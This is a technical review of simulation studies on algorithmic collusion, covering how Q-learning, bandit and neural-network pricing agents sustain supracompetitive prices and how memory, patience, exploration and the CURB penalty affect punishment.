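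Some of these agents remembered past actions and valued later profits, so they could in principle have learned to punish. Waltman and Kaymak also tested agents that did neither and so could not have learned to punish, but these agents produced even less. Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, takes this as a sign that the high profits may be spurious, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that the agents had failed to learn the best strategy. The far-sighted agents may still have been punishing each other, but their low output is not evidence that they were.

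### Ten million sessions with fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues therefore examined strategies as well as outcomes. They used the logit market described earlier, with two firms, fifteen prices and one period of memory. Each agent observed its own profit and both firms' previous prices. They paired each of 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with each of 100 rates of exploration decay, and ran 1,000 sessions for every pair.

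The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration decay. It tended to be highest when agents learned slowly and explored for a long time, but learning too slowly or exploring for too long lowered it. At the combination that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the average was 0.85, and the 1,000 sessions ended in several different ways.

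| Final prices | Share of sessions | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, same for both firms | 27.7% | 0.87 |
| Constant, different for each firm | 36.6% | 0.86 |
| Cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 0.85 |
| Cycle of three or more periods | 11.9% | 0.79 |

Prices were thus constant in about 64 percent of sessions. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the two-period cycles may occur because agents alternate around a price that is not on the price list, and that the longer cycles may reflect the difficulty of coordinating by trial and error. Even when both firms settled on the same constant price, it ranged from 1.62 to 1.97 across sessions, and the most common price, 1.78, accounted for only about a fifth of these cases. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, argues that average prices and profits hide this variety, and that researchers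 should expect it because theory allows many equilibria.

The main evidence for punishment comes from forced price cuts. Calvano and colleagues froze the trained policies and made one agent charge its most profitable one-period price. The other agent cut its price in response, and prices then recovered over several periods. The forced cut lost money for the agent that made it in more than 95 percent of cases. The researchers also note that agents without memory or foresight learned to price close to the Nash level in this market, and infer that agents that do not price competitively must have learned some other strategy.

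Training sessions needed about 400,000 periods to converge when exploration was limited, an average of 850,000 in the middle of the tested range, and several million when exploration was extensive. These numbers are hard to reconcile with real markets, because a period must be long enough for customers to react to a new price. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which prices changed about once an hour, a pace at which a million periods would take 114 years.

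Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise well before the agents converge, and that firms could train their programs in a simulated market first. A session in their experiments takes a few seconds of computing time. But training in simulation helps only if an agent's strategy still works against competitors it didn't train against.

### More firms, unequal costs and unstable demand

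Calvano and colleagues then changed the market one feature at a time. They kept the learning rate and exploration decay the same, except in one test with three firms, where they lowered the learning rate and made the agents explore more.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Baseline with two firms | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Three firms, more exploration and a lower learning rate | about 0.75 |
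| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm's cost cut from 1 to 0.75 | 0.81 |
| One firm's cost cut from 1 to 0.5 | 0.76 |
| One firm's cost cut from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Random demand, small shocks | 0.80 |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 0.70 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Theory predicts that collusion is harder with more firms, and the profit gain does fall as firms are added. But part of the fall probably comes from poorer learning. Each agent's table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. By the formula Calvano and colleagues use to count random visits, an entry that is visited about twenty times with two firms is visited about once with three. With four firms, only about one entry in twenty is visited at random. Agents visit the entries they use in normal play much more often, but most of a four-firm agent's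 table still holds its starting values, so its responses to unusual prices are largely untrained. Calvano and colleagues nevertheless report that punishments tended to be longer and harsher in the larger markets than with two firms.

When costs are unequal, the firms have to settle both how high prices should be and how to divide the profit. In the most unequal market, one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.25. Total profit would have been highest if the low-cost firm had expanded and the high-cost firm had shrunk. Instead, the high-cost firm gained more from collusion, with a ratio of profit to Nash profit 44 percent higher than the low-cost firm's. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the agents still coordinated, but on an outcome that did not maximise total profit.

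In the random-demand experiments, the appeal of buying nothing changed from period to period, and agents chose prices without knowing its current value. These shocks made profits harder to interpret, but agents could still detect price cuts because each saw its rival's last price. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, studied Q-learners that do observe the state of demand. At high discount factors, they charged the same supracompetitive price whether demand was high or low, a pattern that Ye attributes to collusive strategies.

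Learned punishment weakened most in simulations where one firm entered and left the market at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods at a time. The two agents' strategies were best replies to each other in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, punishments were mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizable share of cases. Profits were still well above the Nash level, so agents can evidently keep much of their extra profit in this market even when their punishments often fail to deter undercutting.

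### Firms that take turns

Klein considers it unlikely that real pricing programs change their prices at the same moment, and therefore has two Q-learners take turns setting prices. Their firms sell identical products that cost nothing to produce, the cheaper firm serves the whole market, and total demand is $1-p$ at a price of $p$. Each agent can choose among seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth, and the monopoly price is 1/2. The agent observes only its rival's current price. It can respond to a price cut without a record of earlier periods, because the lower price is still in force when its turn comes.

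Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 periods each. In 667 of them, each agent's strategy was a best reply to the other's and profits were above the competitive benchmark. Of these, 241 reached the monopoly price. Klein used a demanding benchmark, the profit from the most competitive price cycle that theory allows in this market. That profit is about half the monopoly profit, whereas firms that priced at cost would earn nothing.

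To see how the agents maintained the monopoly price, Klein forced one of them to undercut in each of those 241 runs. Prices spiralled down and recovered after several periods, and the agent that undercut lost money overall. The loss was certain in advance, because Klein had already established that neither agent in these runs could gain by changing its strategy, but the test showed how the punishment unfolded.

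The result depended on a short price list. When Klein allowed 25 prices instead of seven, almost no runs ended in an equilibrium. The firms undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price, and the process began again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth price cycle and often observe it in petrol markets. In the simulations, the same firm always made the costly jump, while its rival earned more by waiting. Average profits remained above the benchmark, but at least one agent in nearly every pair could have done better with a different strategy. Agents coped better with a longer list in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the average profit gain was still 0.70 with 100 prices.

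### Algorithms compared with people

Experiments with algorithms alone cannot show whether people would have kept prices just as high. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put both into the same simple market. Two or three firms sell identical products to 60 customers, each of whom will pay up to 4. Firms choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, customers buy from the cheapest, and firms tied for the lowest price share the sales. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1 and the monopoly price is 4. The Q-learners observe all prices from the previous period and use a discount factor of 0.95. The participants played three games against different opponents. After each round, the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing, which gave them a reason to care about later profits similar to the Q-learners' discount factor.

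The table shows average market prices. For the algorithms, Werner ran 1,000 simulations for each market size.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.97 | 2.26 |
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second game | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |

Two algorithms kept prices much higher than two people did, but with three firms the algorithms' advantage had disappeared by the third game. Calvano and colleagues had suggested, from comparing their own results with earlier laboratory studies, that adding firms hurts algorithms less than people. Werner found the opposite within a single market, where a third firm lowered the algorithms' average price by 1.72 and the experienced participants' by only 0.44.

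The people played only 53 rounds across their three games, whereas the two-firm algorithms still chose at random half the time after about 69 million periods. The algorithms therefore reached the near-monopoly price of 3.97 through very long training, although Werner reports supracompetitive prices across a wide range of learning and exploration rates.

The algorithms' strategies made price cuts unprofitable in 81.4 percent of the two-firm simulations and 62.7 percent of the three-firm ones. Because the market has so few prices, Werner could also classify the strategies. Across all learning and exploration rates, 34 percent of two-firm simulations produced some form of win-stay lose-shift, in which punishment lasts one period. At the rates used for the table above, the share was 39 percent. Almost no algorithms learned grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which fits the results from the two-price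 market.

Werner then ranked the algorithms by a score that combines an agent's expected earnings, averaged over all possible previous prices, with how often its choice is the best one. The 100 highest-scoring two-firm algorithms all used the same win-stay lose-shift rule. But the score favours this kind of strategy, because a rule that returns quickly to high prices will do well from most starting points.

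Werner's profits show why the rule works better with two firms than with three. Two firms that both charge 4 earn 120 each. If one undercuts to 3, it earns 180, a gain of 60, but in the next period both charge 1 and earn 30 each, a loss of 90. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth 85.5, so undercutting does not pay. Three firms that all charge 4 earn only 80 each. A firm that undercuts then gains 100, while one period at a price of 1 costs it 60, or 57 after discounting. One period of punishment is too short to deter undercutting, but two periods would cost the firm about 111 and deter it.

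Longer punishments were common among the three-firm algorithms, accounting for 46 percent of simulations at the chosen learning and exploration rates and 53 percent of the 100 highest-scoring algorithms. Another 26 percent of those top algorithms used the same win-stay lose-shift rule as the best one, whose single punishment period would not deter a firm from undercutting the monopoly price. Across the full range of rates, 53 percent of three-firm simulations ended with every firm charging the competitive price.

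Werner also froze the highest-scoring algorithm for each market size and let people play against it. One person and one algorithm reached an average price of 2.61, about the same as the 2.48 that two people averaged over all three games. With two people and one algorithm, the average was 1.32, below the 1.86 that three people reached. This may be because the algorithm charges 4 only after all firms have charged 4 or all have charged 1, and two people who do not know this rule may rarely produce either combination. When two of the three firms used the algorithm, the average price rose to 2.48.

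### Learners that use neural networks

To speed up learning, Frick replaced the Q-learning table with soft actor-critic, which trains one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, so the agents can choose any price in a range instead of one from a fixed list. They learn how much to explore in each situation, and they maximise average profit per period, so they need no discount factor. Frick otherwise kept Calvano and colleagues' market, including one period of memory.

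Frick ran 100 simulations of about 50,000 periods each, or nearly six years of hourly price changes. Prices first fell towards the Nash level and then rose. By the end, profit gains ranged from 0.10 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.30. Agents pricing at random would achieve a higher profit gain than this mean, 0.40 according to Frick and about 0.50 based on den Boer and colleagues' figures for the fifteen-price market. The profits alone therefore give little reason to think that the agents had learned to cooperate, and the evidence for punishment comes from how they responded to price cuts.

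To test this, Frick froze the policies, let the agents play for 50 periods, and then forced one of them to charge the price that would earn it the most in a single period. This price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests (95 percent confidence interval: 30 to 43 percent). Frick's abstract calls this a share of simulations, but it is a share of individual tests, one for each agent in each simulation. When the cut was unprofitable, both agents lowered their prices after it and then gradually raised them again.

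A price cut can be unprofitable without being punished. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41 percent of cuts were already unprofitable. A firm near the Nash price gains almost nothing by undercutting, so a slight response or a small error in the agents' play can turn the gain into a loss. The share of unprofitable cuts fell to 29 percent after 30,000 periods and then rose to 36 percent. The price paths are therefore a necessary part of Frick's evidence, because the percentage could be similar with much less punishment.

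In the other 64 percent of cases, the cut was profitable, but usually only slightly. Frick reports typical gains on the order of hundredths of a percent of profit over 100 periods. The gains would be about as small with no punishment at all, so their size is not evidence that punishment was almost strong enough. For example, when both firms charge 1.56, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.30, the best undercut raises a firm's profit by about 1 percent for one period, or 0.01 percent over 100 periods, even if the rival never reacts. If the rival never reacted, the firm could also repeat the cut and collect the extra 1 percent every time. Frick did find some punishment in about a fifth of the simulations with profitable cuts, but it was too weak to deter them and did not strengthen with more training.

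With three agents, the mean profit gain was about 0.25, and 30 percent of cases were successful. With four agents, profits were even lower, and the agents needed about 100,000 periods before their punishments made a substantial share of price cuts unprofitable.

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another widely used method that trains neural networks. These agents reached profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, far faster than the soft actor-critic agents and with much higher profits. They charged high prices whatever their rival had done. Ranking the algorithms by profit would therefore have put proximal policy optimisation first, even though its agents did not punish. The same caution applies to wider comparisons such as Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who use price and profit indices to compare Q-learning, two neural-network methods and a search method called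 particle swarm optimisation in three types of market with changing demand.

### Traders who cannot see each other's moves

Slow learning matters less in financial markets, where, as Calvano and colleagues note, millions of interactions can take place within days or even hours. But a trader often cannot see what its rivals have done, which makes it harder to punish the right one. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market and found two ways for Q-learners to earn supracompetitive profits.

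In each period, several speculators receive private information about an asset's value and decide how much to trade. Heavy trading moves the price towards the asset's true value and leaves less profit for everyone. The speculators would earn most as a group by trading cautiously, but each can gain for one period by trading aggressively, much as a firm gains by undercutting. Their programs observe the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price, but not one another's trades, so the programs can infer aggressive trading only from an unusually large price movement. Noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, also move the price and make this inference less reliable.

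When there is little noise and many of the other investors respond to prices but not to news about the asset, the programs learn what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously until the price moves too far, then trade aggressively for a time. Dou and colleagues explain how trial and error leads there:

1. During early exploration, aggressive trading earns the most, because rivals choose at random. The programs come to prefer it.
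2. Once they all trade aggressively, profits fall, and so do their estimates of what aggressive trading is worth.
3. Occasional exploration reveals that cautious trading pays better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Cautious trading then keeps price movements moderate, so the same situation recurs.
4. After a large price movement, aggressive trading is still the best choice. A program that trades too heavily therefore sets off aggressive trading by the others.

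The first two steps resemble the calculation for the two-price market, where agents abandon the low price only after it has earned them less than they had estimated for long enough. The last step produces a punishment even though no program represents its rivals or intends to deter them.

With more noise, or fewer investors who ignore the news, price-trigger strategies break down, but profits remain supracompetitive because the programs share a learning bias. If noise traders happen to move the price against a program that is trading aggressively, it records a large loss, stops trading aggressively and rarely gets the experience that would correct its underestimate of that strategy. If they move the price in its favour, it keeps trading aggressively, and further experience corrects the overestimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Aggressive trading has more variable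 results than cautious trading, so the programs abandon it too often and all end up trading cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategies.

The two mechanisms also respond differently to changes in the market or the programs. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report that less noise strengthens collusion based on price triggers but weakens collusion based on the learning bias. Making the programs more patient increases collusion based on price triggers but has little effect on collusion based on the bias, which comes from undervaluing aggressive trading and does not depend on future punishment. A higher forgetting rate, at which new results replace old estimates more quickly, increases profits from the bias because a single unlucky trade counts for more.

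## Memory and patience

Pricing experiments can remove agents' memory or patience, much as Dou and colleagues compared more and less patient trading programs. An agent needs memory to punish a rival, and the rival must care about later profits to be deterred. If high prices disappear when either memory or patience is removed, punishment was plausibly sustaining them.

Calvano and colleagues rely on this argument when they infer that their agents had learned more than one-shot pricing. The argument holds only if memory and patience affect prices through punishment alone, but both also change how agents learn. Memory makes the table larger, and the discount factor changes how quickly new profits replace old estimates. If high prices came from poor learning, removing memory or patience might also lower prices by improving the learning.

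### Agents with no memory

An agent with no memory has only one situation to consider, so its table shrinks from 3,375 entries to 15, one for each price. Calvano and colleagues report in their online appendix that these agents had an average profit gain of 0.185, which corresponds to a steady price of about 1.525. Agents that remember one period had a gain of 0.85, which corresponds to a price of about 1.77. Most of the memoryless agents' gain can be explained by the price list, which can produce a gain of about 0.12 by itself. Both agents played a best reply in 27 percent of sessions, and in the others, failing to do so cost them less than 2 percent of their profit on average.

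In this comparison, the researchers not only removed memory but also set the discount factor to 0, raised the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.25 and made exploration fade 25 times as fast. They had good reasons for these changes. When neither agent remembers anything, today's price cannot affect tomorrow's, so the discount factor is irrelevant in theory, and a small table needs less exploration. But each memoryless agent could still try every price hundreds of times at random, far more often than an agent with memory can try every price in every situation. An agent that had merely failed to discover profitable price cuts would also be more likely to find them with such a small table. The memoryless result is therefore consistent with both Calvano and colleagues' explanation and the view that agents with memory price high because they have not learned enough.

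### Agents that remember two periods

Longer memory allows richer strategies. With two prices and one period of memory, two firms that have both just priced low must either return to the high price at once or stay low for ever, because they cannot tell how long the low prices have lasted. With two periods of memory, they could punish for exactly two periods and then stop. Extra memory matters less when there are many prices, because agents can infer from the last pair of prices how far a recovery has gone. For example, two agents could respond to a cut by both charging 1.54, then 1.62, then 1.70. Calvano and colleagues make this point to defend using one period of memory, and Frick describes agents that return to high prices in this way, each matching the other's small increases.

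The cost of longer memory is a much larger table. With $m$ prices, $n$ firms and $k$ periods of memory, the number of situations is

$$m^{nk},$$

and each situation needs $m$ entries. For two firms with fifteen prices, going from one period to two raises the number of situations from 225 to 50,625 and the number of entries from 3,375 to 759,375. At the exploration decay used in the main experiments, an agent makes about 250,000 random choices in an entire run, so random choice can reach at most a third of these entries.

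An untrained entry still influences prices because the starting values favour a price of about 1.58, the best reply to a rival that prices at random. An agent that has been charging 1.78 may therefore cut its price in an unfamiliar situation without having learned to punish.

The table below gives the appendix results for each memory length. The last row is for four firms with one period of memory, whose tables have the same number of entries as those of two firms with two periods. The last two columns come from forcing one agent to make its most profitable one-period price cut.

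| Market and memory | Profit gain | Sessions where all agents play a best reply | Sessions where the cut is unprofitable | Rival's average price change after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, one period | 0.85 | 51% | 94% | −13% |
| Two firms, two periods | 0.57 | 37% | 44% | −3% |
| Four firms, one period | 0.56 | 72% | 90% | −8% |

With two periods of memory, agents barely responded to price cuts, and most cuts were profitable. Theory doesn't explain this, because an agent can always ignore the older period, so any pair of strategies that is an equilibrium with one period of memory is still an equilibrium with two. The decline must come from learning, and Calvano and colleagues report that more exploration restores some of the lost profit. Table size cannot be the whole explanation, because the four-firm agents had equally large tables and still made 90 percent of cuts unprofitable.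 Punishment may also be harder to learn because a price cut stays in a two-period memory for longer, so the agents face more unfamiliar situations before they return to their usual prices.

Longer memories helped Sandholm and Crites' Q-learners, but their game had only two actions, so the tables stayed small. The two-period result offers some support for the removal argument, since profits and punishments weakened together. But poorer learning could have caused both, and a profit gain of 0.57 is still high for agents whose punishments failed in more than half of sessions.

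### High prices from agents that ignore their rivals

Other kinds of learner reach high prices with no memory of past prices at all. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied firms that treat pricing as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. Each firm records the average profit it has earned at each price and ignores its rival altogether. It then charges the price with the highest index. In the basic version of the algorithm, the index is

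$$\bar\pi_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}},$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is the average profit at price $k$, $n_k$ is the number of times the firm has charged it, and $t$ is the current period. The second term is large for prices the firm has seldom tried, so it goes back to them occasionally.

Hansen and colleagues prove that two such firms end up charging the high price almost always if they have two prices to choose from, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and demand is not random. The profits from the two-price market described earlier show why:

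1. An untried price has an infinite index, so each firm tries both prices in the first two periods. Suppose both happen to start with the high price. Each then has a record of 0.3375 for the high price and 0.2229 for the low one.
2. The two records are identical and the rule involves no chance, so the firms make the same choice in every later period.
3. Neither firm ever charges the low price while the other charges the high one, so neither discovers that undercutting earns 0.3679. Both continue to try the low price, but always together and less and less often.

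If the firms start with different prices, each records 0.1180 for the high price and 0.3679 for the low one. Their records are again identical, so they choose the same price from the third period on, and the misleading first results gradually lose influence.

The simulations used a refined version of the algorithm, 91 prices and two million periods. A firm charging $p$ against a rival charging $r$ sold $0.48-0.9p+0.6r$ units and had no costs, which gives a Nash price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. The simulations also added random noise to profits. Long-run prices were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash price when there was a lot of noise, and from the monopoly price when there was very little.

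Ignoring a rival can lead a firm to exactly the monopoly price, as the demand formula shows. If the rival's price always moves with the firm's own, the firm sells $0.48-0.3p$ at price $p$, and its best price appears to be 0.80. If the rival stays at 0.40 while the firm experiments, the firm sells $0.72-0.9p$, and its best price is 0.40. Noise makes the firms try different prices at different times, so each learns how many customers it could win by undercutting.

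Hansen and colleagues checked this explanation by changing how closely the two firms' prices moved together. When one firm matched the other's price, prices reached the monopoly level however much noise there was. When both firms instead charged a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise the price with the best average, they always ended at the Nash price.

That last result matters for the removal argument because Calvano and colleagues' memoryless agents also explored at random and independently. Their low prices may be due as much to how they explored as to their lack of memory. Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless agents, like those in Conjeaud's theorem, earned more than the Nash profit. High prices are thus possible without memory, but this does not show that the agents with memory in the 2020 experiments were making the same mistake.

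Sellers may well use pricing programs that ignore competitors' prices. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4 percent of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon used pricing algorithms that took those prices into account.

### Agents that see only their own past price

Calvano and colleagues' control removed an agent's memory of both its own price and its rival's. An agent needs to remember only its rival's price to punish the rival, so a closer test would remove only that memory. Courthoud (2021) ran this test in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*. The agents had the usual learning rate, exploration decay and discount factor, but each could observe only its own price from the previous period. Courthoud also made the two products closer substitutes and reduced the number of available prices to five, so each agent's table had 25 entries.

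Across 100 simulations, average prices and profits were closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. Courthoud then froze the policies and forced one agent to make its most profitable one-period price cut. The rival could not see the cut and kept its price unchanged. The agent that cut its price lowered it further in the next period, then returned to its usual price. Its profit rose in the period of the cut and fell below the usual level afterwards, which Courthoud calls self-punishment.

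The pattern persists because an agent judges a price cut partly by what it would do next:

1. Late in training, the agent occasionally cuts its price at random and earns a higher profit for one period.
2. It is now in the situation that follows a low price of its own. Its table there favours an even lower price, which earns less than usual.
3. The update for the original cut includes the value of this new situation, so the cut looks like a bad choice even though the rival never reacted.
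4. To find out that it could simply have continued at the first low price, the agent would have to explore twice in a row. When it explores 1 percent of the time, that happens about once in 10,000 periods.

In the theory of repeated games, a punishment must make undercutting unprofitable whatever the undercutter does next. This case doesn't meet that definition, because the rival's price never changes. An agent that kept charging its best reply would earn more in every period, and the cut is unprofitable only because the agent chooses a poor follow-up price. When Courthoud retrained one agent against its frozen partner, the retrained agent found a more profitable strategy.

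The experiment also bears on a proposal by the economist Joseph Harrington, who suggested in 2018 that, in a simple simulated market like this one, the rule should be to prohibit algorithms that condition their prices on a rival's past prices. (He did not recommend the rule for real markets.) The rule would prevent agents from punishing a rival, since they could not respond to its prices. But it would allow both Courthoud's agents and Hansen and colleagues' firms, all of which can charge close to the monopoly price. An authority that wants to prevent high prices therefore cannot approve an algorithm merely because it does not observe its rivals.

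Courthoud's result is also the most direct evidence against the removal argument, because prices stayed high after agents lost the one input they need to punish a rival. But it comes from a different market with far fewer prices to choose from, so it does not show what Calvano and colleagues' agents would have done under the same restriction.

### Agents that care less about the future

In the standard market, the average profit gain falls smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent as the discount factor is lowered to 0.35, barely above the 12 percent that the price list alone can produce. The gain rises slightly below 0.35, and it declines when the discount factor is very close to 1.

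The removal argument predicts the steep fall, but the simplest theory does not match it. Calvano and colleagues note that profits start to fall well before the discount factor drops to about 0.40, the threshold for sustaining the monopoly price by permanent reversion to the Nash price. Even at 0.35, permanent reversion could sustain a price of 1.775.

Short punishments would explain part of the difference. Suppose both agents charge 1.775, and a price cut leads both to charge 1.54 for one period before returning to 1.775. The best cut gains about 0.031 and the punishment costs about 0.072, so the threshold is 0.44, compared with 0.24 for permanent reversion. Agents that learn brief punishments therefore need more patience than permanent reversion would require, and their prices should begin to fall earlier.

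But the discount factor also changes the speed of learning. Once an agent has been earning a steady profit $\pi$, the correct table entry is $\pi/(1-\delta)$, so one period's profit makes up a share $1-\delta$ of it. With a learning rate of $\alpha$, the weight of the latest profit in an update is therefore

$$\alpha(1-\delta).$$

With a learning rate of 0.15, agents replace old information at a rate of 0.0075 when the discount factor is 0.95, 0.0975 when it is 0.35 and 0.15 when it is 0. Agents with a discount factor of 0.35 replace it thirteen times as fast as the baseline agents, whose discount factor is 0.95. Fast replacement makes estimates unreliable while the rival is still exploring, because a few chance encounters can outweigh everything the agent learned earlier.

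Calvano and colleagues believe that this explains the small rise in profits at very low discount factors. Punishment cannot be the cause, since an agent with a discount factor of 0 gives no weight to future profits. The rise shows that the discount factor can affect prices through learning alone. A cleaner test of patience would lower the learning rate along with the discount factor to keep $\alpha(1-\delta)$ constant. At a discount factor of 0.35, that would mean a learning rate of about 0.0115, less than half the lowest rate in Calvano and colleagues' main experiments.

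As the discount factor approaches 1, the weight of new profits approaches zero. Calvano and colleagues attribute the decline in profits in this range to a well-known failure of Q-learning. In theory, very patient agents have more ways to sustain high prices, but this failure may leave them earning less than moderately patient ones.

### Replacing discounting with average profit

The failure at discount factors near 1 is awkward because real firms that change prices often would have discount factors in that range. Frick points out that a discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour implies a yearly discount factor of about $10^{-77}$, so a firm would effectively ignore next year's profits. A firm that discounts profits at 5 percent a year and changes prices every hour has a discount factor of about 0.999994 per period. At a learning rate of 0.15, each new profit would then have a weight of less than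 one in a million in a Q-learning table.

Maximising average profit, as Frick's agents do, avoids this problem. Each agent keeps a running estimate of its average profit, $\bar\pi$, and judges a price by the total amount by which subsequent profits exceed or fall short of it. In place of the discounted estimate used in Q-learning, the agent uses

$$\pi-\bar\pi+v(s'),$$

where $v(s')$ is the value of the next situation measured in the same way. (The full version also rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its prices.) A price cut that earns 0.031 above the average and leads to one period at 0.072 below it has a total of −0.041. The agent can thus learn that punishment makes cutting unprofitable without using a discount factor.

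Frick has another reason for switching from discounted to average profit, which applies when the agents use neural networks. A Q-learning table can store a separate choice for every situation, so one strategy can be the best in all of them. A network that adjusts its price in one situation also changes its prices in others. One network may then earn more than another from some starting prices and less from others, and discounted profit does not determine which is better overall. Average profit ranks them, provided that the long-run average does not depend on where the agents start.

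The change makes the removal argument harder to test, because these agents have no discount factor to lower. Frick still has to choose one to evaluate a forced price cut, even though the agents didn't use it when they learned. Suppose a cut raises profit by 20 percent for one period and nothing else changes. The average gain is 10 percent over two periods but only 0.2 percent over 100, so the result depends on how many periods the researcher includes. With a discount factor of 0.95, the average gain settles at about 1 percent as the number of periods grows. Frick uses that value to match earlier work and notes that a lower one would make more price cuts count as profitable.

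### Penalising agents for reacting to each other

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) propose a more targeted intervention, CURB, in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. It leaves an agent's memory and patience intact but penalises the agent during training if its prices depend on whether its rival has just undercut it.

The penalty is based on a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the total variation distance. Let $P_D(a)$ be the share of periods in which an agent charges price $a$ after its rival has defected, and $P_C(a)$ the same share after its rival has cooperated. The distance is

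$$TV=\frac12\sum_a\left|P_D(a)-P_C(a)\right|.$$

$TV$ is 0 if the agent prices the same way after a defection as after cooperation, and 1 if it never charges the same price after one as after the other. In the pricing experiments, a rival's price counts as a defection if it is below the median of its last 500 prices. The agent learns from its profit minus $\lambda\,TV$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

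This measure would also give a positive distance for an agent that followed its rival's price down only because a lower price now earned more, not to punish the rival. If prices fall under the penalty, it could therefore be because the penalty suppresses ordinary adjustment as well as punishment.

Sivachandran and Paleja first prove that an agent cannot sustain prices by punishment without a minimum distance, $\varepsilon^*$, which depends on the discount factor and on how much the punishment costs. Their main theorem concerns strategies that prescribe a normal path and a punishment path for each player, where each player's strategy is optimal after any history. It states that if learning settles on such strategies and

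$$\lambda>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\varepsilon^*-2\eta},$$

the normal and punishment paths must be identical, so nobody punishes. Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible profits in a period, and $\eta$ is the largest share of rival moves that the agent misclassifies. The theorem covers two players and does not guarantee that prices end up at the Nash level.

The theorem is difficult to use as an explanation of the experiments for two reasons. The first is the size of the penalty it requires. Sivachandran and Paleja measure profit as a share of the monopoly profit, and on that scale possible profits in the standard market span a range of about 1. Since $\varepsilon^*$ cannot exceed 1, the theorem requires a penalty strength of at least about 1. For permanent reversion from the monopoly price to the Nash price at a discount factor of 0.95, it requires about 3. The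 strongest penalty in the experiments was 0.5.

The other difficulty is in the proof, where Q-learning is assumed to settle only on the strategy that is best overall once the penalty is included. Q-learning compares prices within a situation, not whole strategies. Because the penalty depends on the agent's whole strategy, it lowers every entry in the table by the same amount and leaves the ranking of prices unchanged, as noted in the proof. A punishing strategy that was stable without the penalty would therefore stay stable with it. In the simulations, the penalty can still affect learning because the measured distance changes over time and the agents update different entries at different moments, but this is not the reason given in the theorem.

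In the standard two-firm market, the average profit gain over 20 runs was 0.88 without the intervention, 0.003 with a penalty strength of 0.2 and 0.002 with 0.5. A strength of 0.05 made little difference, and 0.10 had a partial effect. With three firms, a strength of 0.2 partly lowered profits, and 0.5 brought them close to the Nash level. The intervention also worked in a Cournot market and substantially reduced profits among agents that used neural networks.

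These figures come from a combination of two interventions. As well as penalising reactions, the full method gives each agent five artificial experiences every 100 periods, in which it undercuts and its rival does not retaliate. Sivachandran and Paleja added them because the penalty alone could leave both agents charging the monopoly price whatever the other did. They also tested the two parts separately at a penalty strength of 0.2:

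| Intervention | Effect on profit gain |
|---|---|
| Artificial experiences only | Close to no intervention |
| Penalty only | Partial reduction |
| Both | Close to zero |

A further test used the penalty alone, at a strength of 0.5, and forced one trained agent to cut its price. Without the penalty, the rival had followed the price down, but now it did not respond, so the penalty had removed the visible punishment.

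If punishment alone had kept prices high, suppressing it should have brought them down to the Nash level. Prices fell only part of the way, which suggests that punishment was not the only cause, although the weaker penalty used in the comparison may have left some punishment in place. Under the full method, prices fell all the way to the Nash level, but this does not show whether punishment was the only cause, because the artificial experiences would also correct an agent that had never learned that undercutting is profitable.

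Lack of such experience does not fully explain the high prices either. Agents that received the artificial experiences without the penalty continued to price high, as one would expect if they kept learning from real retaliation that undercutting was a mistake. The most natural reading is that punishment and incomplete learning both supported the high prices, and that either was enough to keep prices well above the Nash level when the other was weakened.

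## Exploration decay and other features of the learning rule

Exploration has to last long enough for agents to discover whether undercutting is profitable. Otherwise prices can stay high without any punishment. Exploration then has to fade, because an agent cannot learn that its rival retaliates while the rival is still pricing mostly at random.

An agent that explores more learns more about its own options, but it also makes its rival's profits noisier, so the rival learns less from each period. Calvano and colleagues point out that exploration can therefore be excessive even if one ignores the profits lost while exploring.

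### Counting random visits

To compare exploration schedules, Calvano and colleagues calculate how often random choice alone brings an agent to a given table entry over an unlimited run. With $n$ firms, $m$ prices and one period of memory, the average number of visits is

$$\nu=\frac{(m-1)^n}{m^{2n+1}\left[1-e^{-\beta(n+1)}\right]}.$$

A visit counts as purely random only if the firms' previous prices, which created the situation, were all random and the agent's current price is random too. With two firms, this requires three random choices. The probability of all three is $e^{-3\beta t}$, which decays three times as fast as the exploration rate.

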